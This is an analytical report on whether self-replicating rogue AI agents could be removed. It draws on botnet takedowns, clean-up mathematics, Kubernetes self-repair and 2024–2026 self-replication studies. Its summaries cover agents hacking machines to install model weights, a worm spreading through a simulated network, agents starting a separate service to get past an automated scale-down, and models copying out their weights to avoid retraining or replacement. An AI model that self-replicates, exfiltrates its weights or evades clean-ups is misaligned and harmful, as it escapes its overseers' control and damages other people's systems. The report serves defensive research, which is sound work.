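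BADBOX 2.0 infected cheap Android television boxes, tablets and other products, some of them before they were sold. CE Pro's *FBI Warns of BADBOX 2.0 Botnet Threat to Smart Homes* (2025) notes that it followed the disruption of the original BADBOX in 2024. Resetting a device normally restores it to its factory condition, so a reset doesn't help if the device was already infected when it left the factory. CyberSec24's *BADBOX Malware Returns on Cheap Android Streaming Devices* (2026) cites Google's estimate of more than 10 million infected devices by April 2025. Defenders had cut more than 500,000 off from their control servers, or about one in twenty if the two figures are comparable.

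BADBOX returned again in November 2026, in a new version that Zorz (2026) covers in *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet*. ThreatRoundup (2026) reports that the security firm HUMAN had disrupted it but expected the operators to adapt, as they had the year before. Owners also can't always rely on the manufacturer for clean software. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) describes a botnet that a device manufacturer, Videostrong, had developed and run for profit.

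These cases probably make removing a large agent look harder than it would be. A server with several GPUs has an owner who pays for it and usually employs someone to look after it, while hardly anyone logs in to a home router. The cases are a better guide to what would happen if small models became able to spread among household devices, as Zhou and Freeman fear.

### Who may clean a private device

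The owner of a device can clean it or pay someone else to do so. An internet provider can update the routers it lends to customers. Other people generally need permission, because many countries make it a crime to enter someone else's computer without authorisation, even to remove malware. Some criminals remove malware without permission. Mirai shut down rival malware on the devices it infected, and Trend Micro remarked that attackers sometimes seemed to be the only people removing infections like VPNFilter.

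American authorities have dealt with this by asking courts to authorise action against large numbers of machines without hearing from each owner. In the KV operation, the FBI changed routers without their owners' consent, then notified the owners directly or through their internet providers. The Justice Department announced a similar January 2024 operation against hundreds of routers that Russian military intelligence was using. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes a third operation, against a botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices in the United States and elsewhere. The Chinese hackers behind the botnet tried to prevent the operation but failed.

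This would help against a rogue agent, but an American court can't by itself make it legal to alter a router in Brazil. The KV operation removed malware only from routers in the United States. The German uninstaller for Emotet cleaned machines in many countries in a single operation, but it used a channel that the police had already seized. Without such a channel, officials might have to break into each machine to clean it, and other governments might object.

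Cleaning can also damage the device. The FBI tested its KV operation extensively on the relevant Cisco and NetGear routers to make sure they would keep working. GPU servers differ much more from one another and may hold years of a company's work, so a court might reasonably hesitate to let officials delete files on thousands of them. The FBI also could only encourage people to throw away their old routers, not force them to.

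Time would be the greatest difficulty. American agencies publicly warned about the hacking campaign in May 2023, and the FBI cleaned the routers that December. An outbreak that doubled every few days would leave no time for a seven-month investigation. Courts would have to approve broad orders within days, probably before anyone fully understood the agent.

### How quickly defenders would have to remove copies

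How much delay defenders can afford depends on two rates. Let *b* be the number of new copies that each copy sets up per day, and *c* the share of existing copies that defenders remove per day. While there are still plenty of machines to infect, the population grows at a rate of *b* − *c*, so that

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ e^((*b* − *c*)*t*)

where *N*₀ is the number of copies at the start and *t* is the time in days. Defenders have to make *c* larger than *b*. If each copy is equally likely to be removed on any given day, copies last 1/*c* days on average.

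With a doubling time of three days, *b* is 0.231, and copies must last less than 4.3 days on average for the population to shrink. If they last ten days, *c* is 0.1 and the population grows by 0.131 per day, doubling every 5.3 days, so removal slows the outbreak but doesn't stop it. If they last only two days, the population halves every 2.6 days, and 1,000 copies fall to about one in 26 days.

Defenders might not notice that they were failing, because the average time a machine stays infected can be much longer than the typical time. Suppose they clean 90% of infected machines in two days, but the other 10% belong to people they can't reach and stay infected for 60 days. The average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60, or 7.8 days. If copies spread equally fast from both kinds of machine, each copy makes an average of 0.231 × 7.8, or about 1.8, new copies before it is removed, so the outbreak keeps growing.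 Defenders would do better to concentrate on the slow 10%. Cutting those 60 days to 20 would bring the average down to 3.8 days, which is just enough to make the outbreak shrink.

They can also use patches and better passwords to reduce *b*, the rate at which copies find new machines. Halving *b* would raise the limit from 4.3 days to 8.7, even if nobody knew where the existing copies were. Without such prevention, Mirai's numbers doubled every 75 minutes at one stage. Owners would have had to restart infected devices within 1.8 hours on average to stop the growth, and few of them can have known that anything was wrong.

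### Why copies often disappear together

Eradication depends on removing the last few copies, which the growth formula doesn't capture because it describes averages. If 1,000 copies exist and defenders have a 99% chance of removing each one, ten survive on average. If the removals are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

Surviving copies may die out by chance instead of starting a new outbreak. If defenders keep removing copies at rate *c*, and *c* is smaller than *b*, the descendants of a single survivor die out with probability *c*/*b*. If copies last ten days on average, this probability is 43% for one survivor but only about one in 4,300 for all ten. If they last five days, it is 87% for one and 24% for ten. In the five-day case, defenders who couldn't find the last ten copies would still have a fair chance of eliminating them, even though they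 were removing copies slightly too slowly to be certain of it.

But removals are seldom independent. Suppose all 1,000 copies run the same harness, and a security company writes a signature, a pattern that its scanners use to recognise a program. If every infected machine has the scanner and the signature has a 99% chance of working, the chance of removing every copy rises from one in 23,000 to 99%. The average number of survivors is still ten, because there is a 1% chance that the signature fails and all 1,000 copies keep running.

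Mirai declined in something like this way. Antonakakis and colleagues compared the number of infected devices on each network in September 2016 and February 2017. Telefónica Colombia had 98.5% fewer, the Vietnamese provider VNPT 90% fewer and the phone company Claro 80% fewer. The researchers took these drops as a sign that certain operators had acted. The three networks accounted for about 30% of the overall fall. Infections also fell after Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers against the variant that had caused an outage on its network in November 2016.

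Earlier research on worms suggested the value of measures that work on every copy at once. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated attempts to contain the 2001 worm Code Red. To keep the worm to a small share of vulnerable machines over the first day, defenders had to react to each new infection within about 20 minutes if they blocked the addresses of infected machines, or within about two hours if they filtered out traffic containing the worm's code. A filter also stops copies on machines that nobody has identified, which a list of addresses cannot do. The study concluded that the internet of the time was not ready for either approach.

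Slammer spread even faster. In January 2003, the number of copies doubled about every 8.5 seconds, so to stop its growth, defenders would have had to remove each copy within about 12 seconds on average. According to Antonakakis and colleagues, it searched for new machines to infect at 1.5 megabytes per second, about 6,000 times the rate of most Mirai devices. It reached most of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too quickly for any person to respond. But a simple filter could hold it back because its copies were identical.

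A large agent would spread far more slowly than Slammer, but its copies might have less in common than Slammer's did. If it attacked each machine with a different method, filtering out one method would stop only some of its attempts. Defenders might still recognise the weights, a very large file that is hard to alter much without making the model worse. But they would need access to a machine's storage to look for the file, and a match wouldn't prove that the copy was rogue if thousands of people used the same open-weight model legitimately.

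A clean-up can also miss many machines for the same reason. A malware signature doesn't help on a computer that has no scanner, and a patch doesn't help if the owner never installs it. The copies left after a first clean-up are therefore likely to be on machines that a second would also miss. VPNFilter's long decline fits this pattern, as does Conficker's survival on millions of computers. If 1% of machines are permanently out of reach, the copies on them will remain even after ten clean-ups.

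### Cloud software that restores what defenders delete

A copy shut down on a cloud service may come back because the cloud's self-healing software restarts it. Many companies use Kubernetes, which runs programs on a group of computers called a cluster. The owner declares how many copies of a program should be running, and a part of Kubernetes called a controller starts or stops copies to maintain that number.

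If a rogue agent is running under such a declaration, the controller will replace any copy a defender stops, usually within seconds, even if the defender stops every copy. The defender might conclude that the agent had broken in again and waste hours looking for the flaw it used. To remove the copies for good, the defender has to delete the declaration or set its number of copies to zero, and the controller will then stop them all itself.

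A backup made after the break-in can also bring an agent back. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes an experiment in which researchers did this for convenience. After an agent had copied itself to a machine, they saved a snapshot of everything on the disk, then loaded it later to begin the next stage. The weights and harness still worked, although in most runs the researchers' own software had to restart the agent.

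Restoring an older snapshot removes the agent but may bring back the flaw or stolen password that let it in, so defenders have to repair a restored machine before they reconnect it. The same applies to the templates from which cloud companies create new machines. If the template is clean and up to date, the owner can delete a thousand infected machines and replace them within an hour or so, but if it contains the agent, every replacement arrives infected, as BADBOX television boxes did.

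### Agents managing their own copies

Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested what AI agents do when they can control how many copies of themselves are running (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Dive into the Agent Matrix*). They ran 21 models on a Kubernetes cluster, ten times each in two scenarios. Each agent was part of a service that answered user requests, and it had permission to change what was running on the cluster. The agents' instructions were to keep the service healthy, with no mention of copying.

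In the first scenario, the service became overloaded and the sensible response was to add a few copies. The researchers recorded how often an agent created more than the task required. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct, an open-weight model, and Claude Sonnet 4 both added copies in all ten trials, but only the Qwen model created too many. It did so in every trial, creating 66 copies in total, compared with 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.

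Zhang and colleagues then told some agents that they weren't allowed to use any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had added copies in nine trials out of ten, now did so in two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped completely. Claude Sonnet 4 still added copies in every trial, according to the paper's table of results, although the paper's discussion gives the impression that all the Claude models stopped. When the researchers also warned the agents that failure would mean being shut down and replaced, o4-mini added copies in three trials instead of two. One extra trial in ten could easily be chance, though the researchers call it a concerning sign of self-preservation.

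The second scenario is closer to a clean-up. An automated process kept reducing the number of copies of a service to free up resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. The process would remove any copies added to the existing service, so the solution that worked was to set up a separate service, which the process didn't affect. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same scenario with matching figures, so the two reports should count as one experiment.

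| Model | Trials in which it added a copy | Trials in which it set up a separate service | Trials with more copies than needed | Extra copies counted over ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 | 7 | 7 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2 | 8 | 90 |
| o4-mini | 10 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

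Only seven of the 21 models and settings that Liu and colleagues list set up a separate service. The rest either failed to add copies or kept adding them to the service that the process was cutting back. Some of the successful agents didn't realise they had succeeded. In one trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a stable new service, noticed that the old one was still shrinking, and created another. The two reports give opposite figures for Qwen3-32B with and without step-by-step reasoning, each swapping the other's results, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning made that model more restrained.

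The researchers had told the agents to keep the service running and had given them the tools to do it, so these results don't show agents defying their owners. A human engineer might have set up a separate service too. The closed models' copies also didn't include the models themselves, which ran on their providers' computers. But the results do show that a routine process for removing copies can fail if it covers only one service and the agent is free to start another. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably find this workaround more often.

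### When deletion prevails over repair

Neither report tested whether the cluster's owner could have removed the copies. The owner almost certainly could have, since every service the agents created was on the same cluster, where an administrator could list them all and delete them together. The agents overcame an automated process with a narrow task, which is much easier than resisting someone who controls the whole system.

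The outcome depends mainly on who can change the declarations. If only the defenders can, automatic repair helps them: once they delete the agent's declaration, the controller removes the copies from every machine and keeps their number at zero. If the agent has stolen an administrator's password, it can restore its declaration as fast as the defenders delete it, so they have to cancel the password first. If they can't regain control of the cluster, they can ask the cloud provider to suspend the account or disconnect the machines. The provider doesn't need the cluster's passwords to do this, so an agent that controlled the cluster couldn't prevent it.

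Owners may be unwilling to delete everything on the cluster that hosts the agent. The cluster may also run a company's website and payment system, and its business would halt until staff had rebuilt them from clean templates. A company that can rebuild in an hour can delete everything before investigating, but one that needs a week will probably try to remove the agent's programs one at a time, which gives the controller, or the agent, the best chance of restoring them.

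Self-repair also works only within the owner's system. A controller can replace a lost copy elsewhere on the same cluster, but it can't break into another company's. Removing 1,000 copies from 20 clusters is therefore closer to dealing with 20 targets than with 1,000. If defenders have a 99% chance of wiping each cluster, independently of the others, they have a 0.99²⁰, or 82%, chance of removing every copy. With the same copies spread among 1,000 owners, the chance was one in 23,000. An average of ten copies survive in both cases, but on the clusters there would usually be none, and failing to wipe one cluster would leave 50.

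## What tests of AI self-replication have shown

The difficulty of a clean-up depends on how reliably an agent can copy itself, which so far has been measured only in laboratories. A complete test would require an agent to find a suitable machine, break in, install its weights and harness, and start a copy that could do the same, all while people tried to stop it. None of the main studies has tested all of this. The early ones tested a few of these steps, usually separately, and three studies published in 2026 combined most of them.

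### From single tasks to whole copies

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at METR tested four simple agents on 12 tasks like those an agent might need to do to survive and replicate. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Google and OpenAI later tested their own models and were also optimistic that self-replication was a long way off.

In two studies, in 2024 and 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that agents built on open-weight models could already set up working copies of themselves. Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a 70% success rate for one 32-billion-parameter model in the Fudan tests. But the researchers had given the agents access to the machine where the copy would run, so the agents didn't have to break in.

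In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that test four abilities: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of their developer's control, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running for long periods. The researchers concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. According to the AI Security Institute, the British government body behind RepliBench, models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to set up copies and keep their access to the machines.

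RepliBench's scores can overstate how reliably a model completes its tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. An agent that solves a task only 7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). This scoring is fair for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but too generous if one failed attempt would alert somebody.

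Scoring the parts separately also doesn't show how likely an agent is to complete all of them. An agent with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The institute warned that success on every component would not guarantee that a model could carry out the whole process.

The institute's measure of self-replication ability nevertheless rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to the Palisade study. Meanwhile, two leading AI companies gave the ability less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved self-replication into a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release.

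### Breaking in and copying

Palisade's study, published in May 2026, was the first to make agents break into a machine and copy a model onto it. In each run, an agent on one machine had to find a flaw in a web application on a second machine, use it to obtain login details, gain full control of that machine, transfer the weights and install the software to run them. The researchers counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered when they tested it.

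| Model | Runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
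| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The share of runs that produced a working copy rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6 in nine months, mainly because the newer model was much better at moving and installing the weights, a very large file. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29 of those. Because Opus 4 could already break in every time, the rise is almost no evidence of progress in hacking.

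Because Claude and GPT are hosted models, the researchers gave these agents the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install instead of their own. If the spread had continued, every agent after the first would have been a Qwen model, with Qwen's lower success rate. The 81% success rate is more useful as a forecast of how well open-weight models might do once they catch up, which is why Palisade included the hosted models.

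The study also emphasises that Qwen3.6-27B, which can run on a single GPU, matched GPT-5.4 at 33%, but the two models had different tasks. Qwen3.6-27B installed its own fairly small weights and passed the copying to a second agent, while GPT-5.4 worked alone and had to install a much larger Qwen model. With so few runs, the true rate for either could plausibly be between about 20% and 50%.

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability, because anyone who deliberately released an agent could reword the instructions or retrain the model to comply. It makes less sense for predicting what an unmodified agent would do, since a copy that refuses to continue stops spreading, just like one that fails. Refusals were also inconsistent, with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refusing in 62% of runs against the first target, 0% against the second and 78% against the third.

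The researchers used those second and third targets to test whether copies could make further copies. Excluding refusals, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. An agent with one attempt at each step would complete all three about one time in a thousand. To overcome these odds, the researchers saved each successful copy and started many attempts from it. A real agent could also try repeatedly, as long as nobody noticed the failures.

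Qwen3.6-27B completed the chain across four countries without this help. Given one prompt, it made all three steps in 2 hours and 41 minutes, breaking in through a different kind of flaw each time. Every copy received the original prompt and began work on the next target by itself. Palisade ended the experiment while the last copy was still running. One successful chain shows that this is possible but not how often it would work.

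The study reports that its targets were easier to attack than real ones. The agents knew the name of the machine they were to attack. Each target had one simple, planted flaw and no firewall or intrusion-detection software. The web applications also held login details for the whole machine, which real ones rarely do. Every target had a GPU big enough to run the model.

An agent on the open internet would have to find such machines. Palisade didn't test this step, which it thinks would probably be the main obstacle. The chain's pace of about 54 minutes per copy therefore shows only how long copying takes once an agent has a suitable target. Defenders would need to know how quickly copies find new machines.

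### A worm loose on a company network

The June study, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, came closer to measuring that rate because its agents chose their own targets within a simulated company network. The network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and smart devices. Five represented servers with GPUs. In each of 15 runs, researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere released one agent from an attacking machine and left it alone for seven days.

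On average, the agents identified the flaws in 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, gained administrator access to 23.1 (70% of the network) and set up copies on 20.4 (62%). The study's figure of 73.8% for the share of the network exploited is based only on the machines whose flaws the agents had identified. Copies produced further copies for about five generations on average, and up to seven. Because an agent could rewrite its own code, the researchers checked each machine directly as well as using the agent's logs.

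Only 44% of attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, so the worm relied on its copies trying again. In most failures, the agent chose a sensible attack and then made a mistake in the code. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, five attempts on each machine would take 94% of them. The agents had a week and took 70%, so some machines must have been much harder to exploit than others.

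The worm also spread more slowly than the number of copies would suggest. In simple models of an outbreak, twice as many copies find new machines twice as fast. Here, the worm spread at a roughly constant rate at first, taking over half the network in about five days, or one machine about every seven hours. It then slowed to about one every 12 hours. This suggests that calculations based on steady doubling, including the ones about clean-ups, could overstate how fast an agent would spread through a single organisation. It doesn't show how an outbreak would grow on the internet, because a network of 33 machines soon runs out of easy targets.

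Most of the copies in these runs included the agent's harness but not its own model. The researchers had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so all the agents got their inference from a shared pool. When an agent took over a machine that represented a GPU server, it started a copy of its harness there but didn't set up the model. The researchers tested model setup separately with real GPUs, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). They warn that the spread might be slower if an attacker started with one machine capable of inference and every copy had to share it.

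The agents also had help with copying. On their own, they repeatedly made errors when installing their software, so the researchers wrote tools that packaged a copy and launched it. With these tools, copying succeeded on 88% of the machines the agents had taken over. A criminal could write similar tools in advance, but an agent that had escaped by accident might not have them.

The study's most worrying result for defenders is that the worm, unlike Slammer, could exploit a flaw soon after it was announced, when many organisations wouldn't yet have installed the patch. Three target machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The researchers gave the agents public information about these flaws, and the agents took control in 41 of 67 attempts.

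But every machine on the network had at least one exploitable flaw, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Every machine could also reach every other, which the researchers describe as a worst case. They deliberately gave the worm no way of hiding. On a well-run network, an agent would have to search for the few weak machines, and each failed attempt might expose it.

### Television boxes and emulated devices

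In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman ran several experiments to test whether an agent could operate without powerful machines. Many headlines combined the experiments and reported a result that nobody had achieved.

The researchers installed the 26-billion-parameter model on the 15 television boxes it ran across; it did not install itself, according to *Claude团队又搞事* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, states that at this speed the model would need 71 to 150 hours, or about three to six days, to set up inference once. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, likewise reports that each copy would take a day or more.

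In another experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model tried to get inference working on nine kinds of hardware and succeeded on eight. According to Wallstreetcn, the model was Qwen3.5-9B and it was installing a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. Unfamiliar hardware is a serious obstacle for ordinary malware because developers have to prepare a version for each type of device. The model doing the installing in this experiment was small enough to run on an ordinary computer, yet it could mostly work out the installation for itself.

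The test that resembled an outbreak used eight cloud machines set up to imitate Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one of them, and the model directing it had to find the others, copy the worm to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model to complete the process, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Zhou and Freeman write that stronger models could also complete it.

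GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself either. It has 744 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), so its weights would take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. It worked from a separate server and installed an 8-billion-parameter model on the devices. As with Opus 4.6 in Palisade's test, the installed model was much weaker than the one that installed it. Disconnecting the server would presumably have ended the spread, because models that small could do the individual steps but not the whole sequence.

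Unlike Palisade's agents and the June worm, GLM-5.2 didn't have to break in, because the devices required no login. Zhou and Freeman acknowledged that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). Saxton tried a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, about the same as one television box, and told it to control only three listed devices. The model reported switching on a garage light that didn't exist. This was one informal trial, but it gives some idea of what a single cheap device can run.

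Zhou and Freeman found that small models could not complete the whole process, which seems to contradict Palisade's result from five months earlier, when a 27-billion-parameter model completed it and also broke into its targets. Hardware probably explains the difference. Palisade's targets had data-centre GPUs, for which there is standard software, and the whole model fitted on one machine. An emulated television box has little memory, and installing a model on it is more awkward. Small models could therefore already replicate on undefended GPU servers in May 2026. Anthropic's forecast was about whether they could soon do so on cheap devices too.

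Another of the October results bears on Segerie and Gedeon's argument that later generations of an agent might be harder to remove. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up inference rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights stayed the same, and only the notes improved, so an agent may be able to pass on what it has learned in a text file, without retraining itself. However, the copies were learning to install a model, and nobody tested whether they could also pass on ways of surviving a clean-up.

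### The forecast for the end of 2026

According to Huxiu, Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They plotted how open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters had scored over time on a general index of AI ability. The scores had been rising by about 13.7 points a year, and the researchers extended that trend until it reached GLM-5.2's level.

In early December the forecast's deadline was still a few weeks away, so it was too early to say that the forecast had failed. A small model matching GLM-5.2's score on the index wouldn't confirm it, because the index doesn't measure success in attacks and the model could still be unable to replicate. Small models might also do better on general tests than on a long, awkward installation where one mistake can ruin the run. To confirm the forecast, somebody would have to repeat the eight-device test with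 a model of under 30 billion parameters and see it complete the whole sequence. Even then, the test devices would have no login, and a model of 27 billion parameters would still need many television boxes to run on.

### Whether agents would try

All three studies from 2026 measured ability, because the researchers told the agents to spread. There is less evidence about whether agents would do so without being told. According to Palisade's study, the AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to 2025, even though the models' ability was rising quickly. This is reassuring about the models tested, but newer models work independently for longer and may behave differently. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model seemed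 to have an opportunity to copy out its weights, it tried to do so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In another study that year, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told they would be replaced. The Kubernetes experiments, in which agents made too many copies while trying to keep a service running, also suggest that an agent may copy itself to achieve another goal.

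In each case, the researchers had created a situation in which copying was useful to the agent. The results are still relevant, because an agent doing a long task may well run into such a situation by accident. But the frequencies depend so heavily on the set-up that they can't be used to estimate how often agents would copy themselves in ordinary use.

### Whether copies would survive

None of these studies tested eradication, because nobody tried to remove the copies while the agents were working. Palisade stopped its chain by ending the experiment. RepliBench included tasks on keeping access to a computer, and models did poorly at them, but those models date from early 2025 and are now a weak guide to current ones. The June researchers say they didn't test whether the worm could persist under active defence.

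The lack of tests against active defenders matters because defenders would affect every stage of replication. They might notice the search for targets, block the transfer of a large file or wipe the new machine before the copy was ready. An agent that succeeds 81% of the time without opposition could do much worse against even a modest monitoring team. It could also adapt to the defenders, but tests without them can't measure how well.

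In the June results, the worm went from one machine to 16 in five days, an average growth rate of (ln 16)/5, or about 0.55 per day. To stop growth at that rate, defenders of that network would have had to remove each copy within about 1.8 days on average. This rough estimate is probably too pessimistic for a typical company, since most of its machines would not have an easily exploited flaw. It could be too optimistic for the future, because the worm spent much of its time waiting for a slow model to respond, and faster models would shorten that wait.

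A better estimate would require an experiment in which one team released the agents and another tried to remove them. Researchers could vary how quickly the defenders cleaned each machine, find the cleaning speed at which the worm stopped growing, and check whether any copies survived. The June team plans to release its simulated network to other researchers and give access to the worm to those it has vetted, so someone else could run this experiment without starting from scratch.

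## Whether the agent would depend on a few providers

In most of these experiments the researchers supplied the computers, and in some they also supplied the model. Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to get both from somebody. If every copy relied on one company for its model or hardware, that company would be a chokepoint.

### How concentrated the infrastructure is

A few companies run much of what people use the internet for, even though the internet's routing has no centre. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon received 26% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, or 61% in total (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). It put no other company above 4%.

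AI hardware is even more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25% and that of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

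In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC, of Taiwan, had 72.5% of the business of making chips that other firms design, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Chip design is more divided in China, where Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's reached 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). But chipmakers have little power over an outbreak that doubles every few days, because existing chips would keep working even if TSMC stopped production.

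Domain names are centralised too, since a single registry controls each ending, such as .com. Blocking a name would disrupt a thin copy that uses it to find a hosted model, but a thick copy that is already running may not need to look up any names.

An agent wouldn't necessarily depend on the largest companies just because they have high market shares. Epoch AI equates Google's quarter of the world's AI computing power with about 5 million Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs. The 29% that the five US companies don't own would then equal nearly 6 million. Paying customers already use most of this hardware, but a thousand copies of a model that needs two H100s would occupy only 2,000 of them, or about one in 2,900.

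Suppose an agent's copies were spread among cloud companies in proportion to market share, and the three largest companies deleted all of theirs on the same day. The remaining 39% would grow back to the original number in log₂(1/0.39), or about 1.4, doublings, which would take about four days if the number of copies doubled every three days. To contain the agent, the three companies would have to keep it out afterwards, and the smaller companies would have to delete their copies and keep it out too.

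### The CrowdStrike and Amazon failures

Two accidents show how much can depend on one provider. The first began on 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to the software it runs on customers' Windows computers, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). An error in the update crashed them. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* reports that it affected machines running a recent version of the software that were online and received the update in the next 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was still widespread because many organisations that use CrowdStrike run critical services.

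If CrowdStrike could recognise a rogue agent, it could send its customers a signature by the same route as the faulty update. But the accident shows only that one company can quickly break millions of machines, which is much easier than removing one program from them. A crash stops the agent along with everything else on the computer, but the agent's files are still on the disk when somebody repairs it. CrowdStrike can also reach only its own customers, and the faulty update went only to Windows machines. It would not have affected the four machines in the chain that *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes, because they all ran Linux.

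The second accident began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected most services in the company's most popular region, Northern Virginia. It also took the messaging service Signal offline for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that maintains the internet names of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. The software left one name with no addresses, so nothing could make a new connection to the database through that name. AWS ran three copies of part of this software in separate zones for redundancy, but the fault arose from an unlucky interaction between two of them. As Baran had warned, spare parts give much less protection when they don't fail independently. The automatic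 repair system couldn't correct the error, so staff had to do it by hand. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours.

A rogue agent on rented servers in Virginia would probably have survived. AWS says that servers already running when the trouble started stayed healthy, but attempts to launch new ones failed for much of the night and the following morning. The agent would have had difficulty adding copies there, though it could have tried another region. Amazon's Kubernetes service also had trouble starting programs, so the service might have failed to replace a deleted copy.

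The outage would have hampered defenders too. For the first hour and a half, many customers had trouble signing in to the page where they manage their servers, and for nearly three hours they couldn't open a support case. A customer who discovered an intruder that night might have been unable to delete or report it.

AWS can close one customer's account without affecting the others, which is a much better way to stop an agent than an outage, but it has to know which account the agent is using. If the agent has broken into a legitimate customer's server, closing the account also shuts down that customer's business. The accidents are good evidence that many people rely on AWS and CrowdStrike, but they don't show how well either company could detect a hostile program disguised as an ordinary one.

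### An agent that calls a hosted model

An agent would be easiest to stop if all its copies were small programs that called the same hosted model. The model's provider could then disable every copy, including any that nobody had found, by blocking the accounts they used.

The provider would have to notice that requests from many accounts came from one agent. It might notice this if the agent's copies sent the model the same unusual goal or the same description of available actions. Detection is harder if the agent uses accounts stolen from real customers, because its requests are mixed with theirs. Blocking those accounts would also cut off the customers.

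An agent blocked by one provider could switch to a competitor's model, so providers would need to warn each other. Few companies offer models good enough to run such an agent, which makes a joint block feasible. If a developer refused to act, its cloud suppliers could also, in principle, shut the model down, though only for all users at once. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI.

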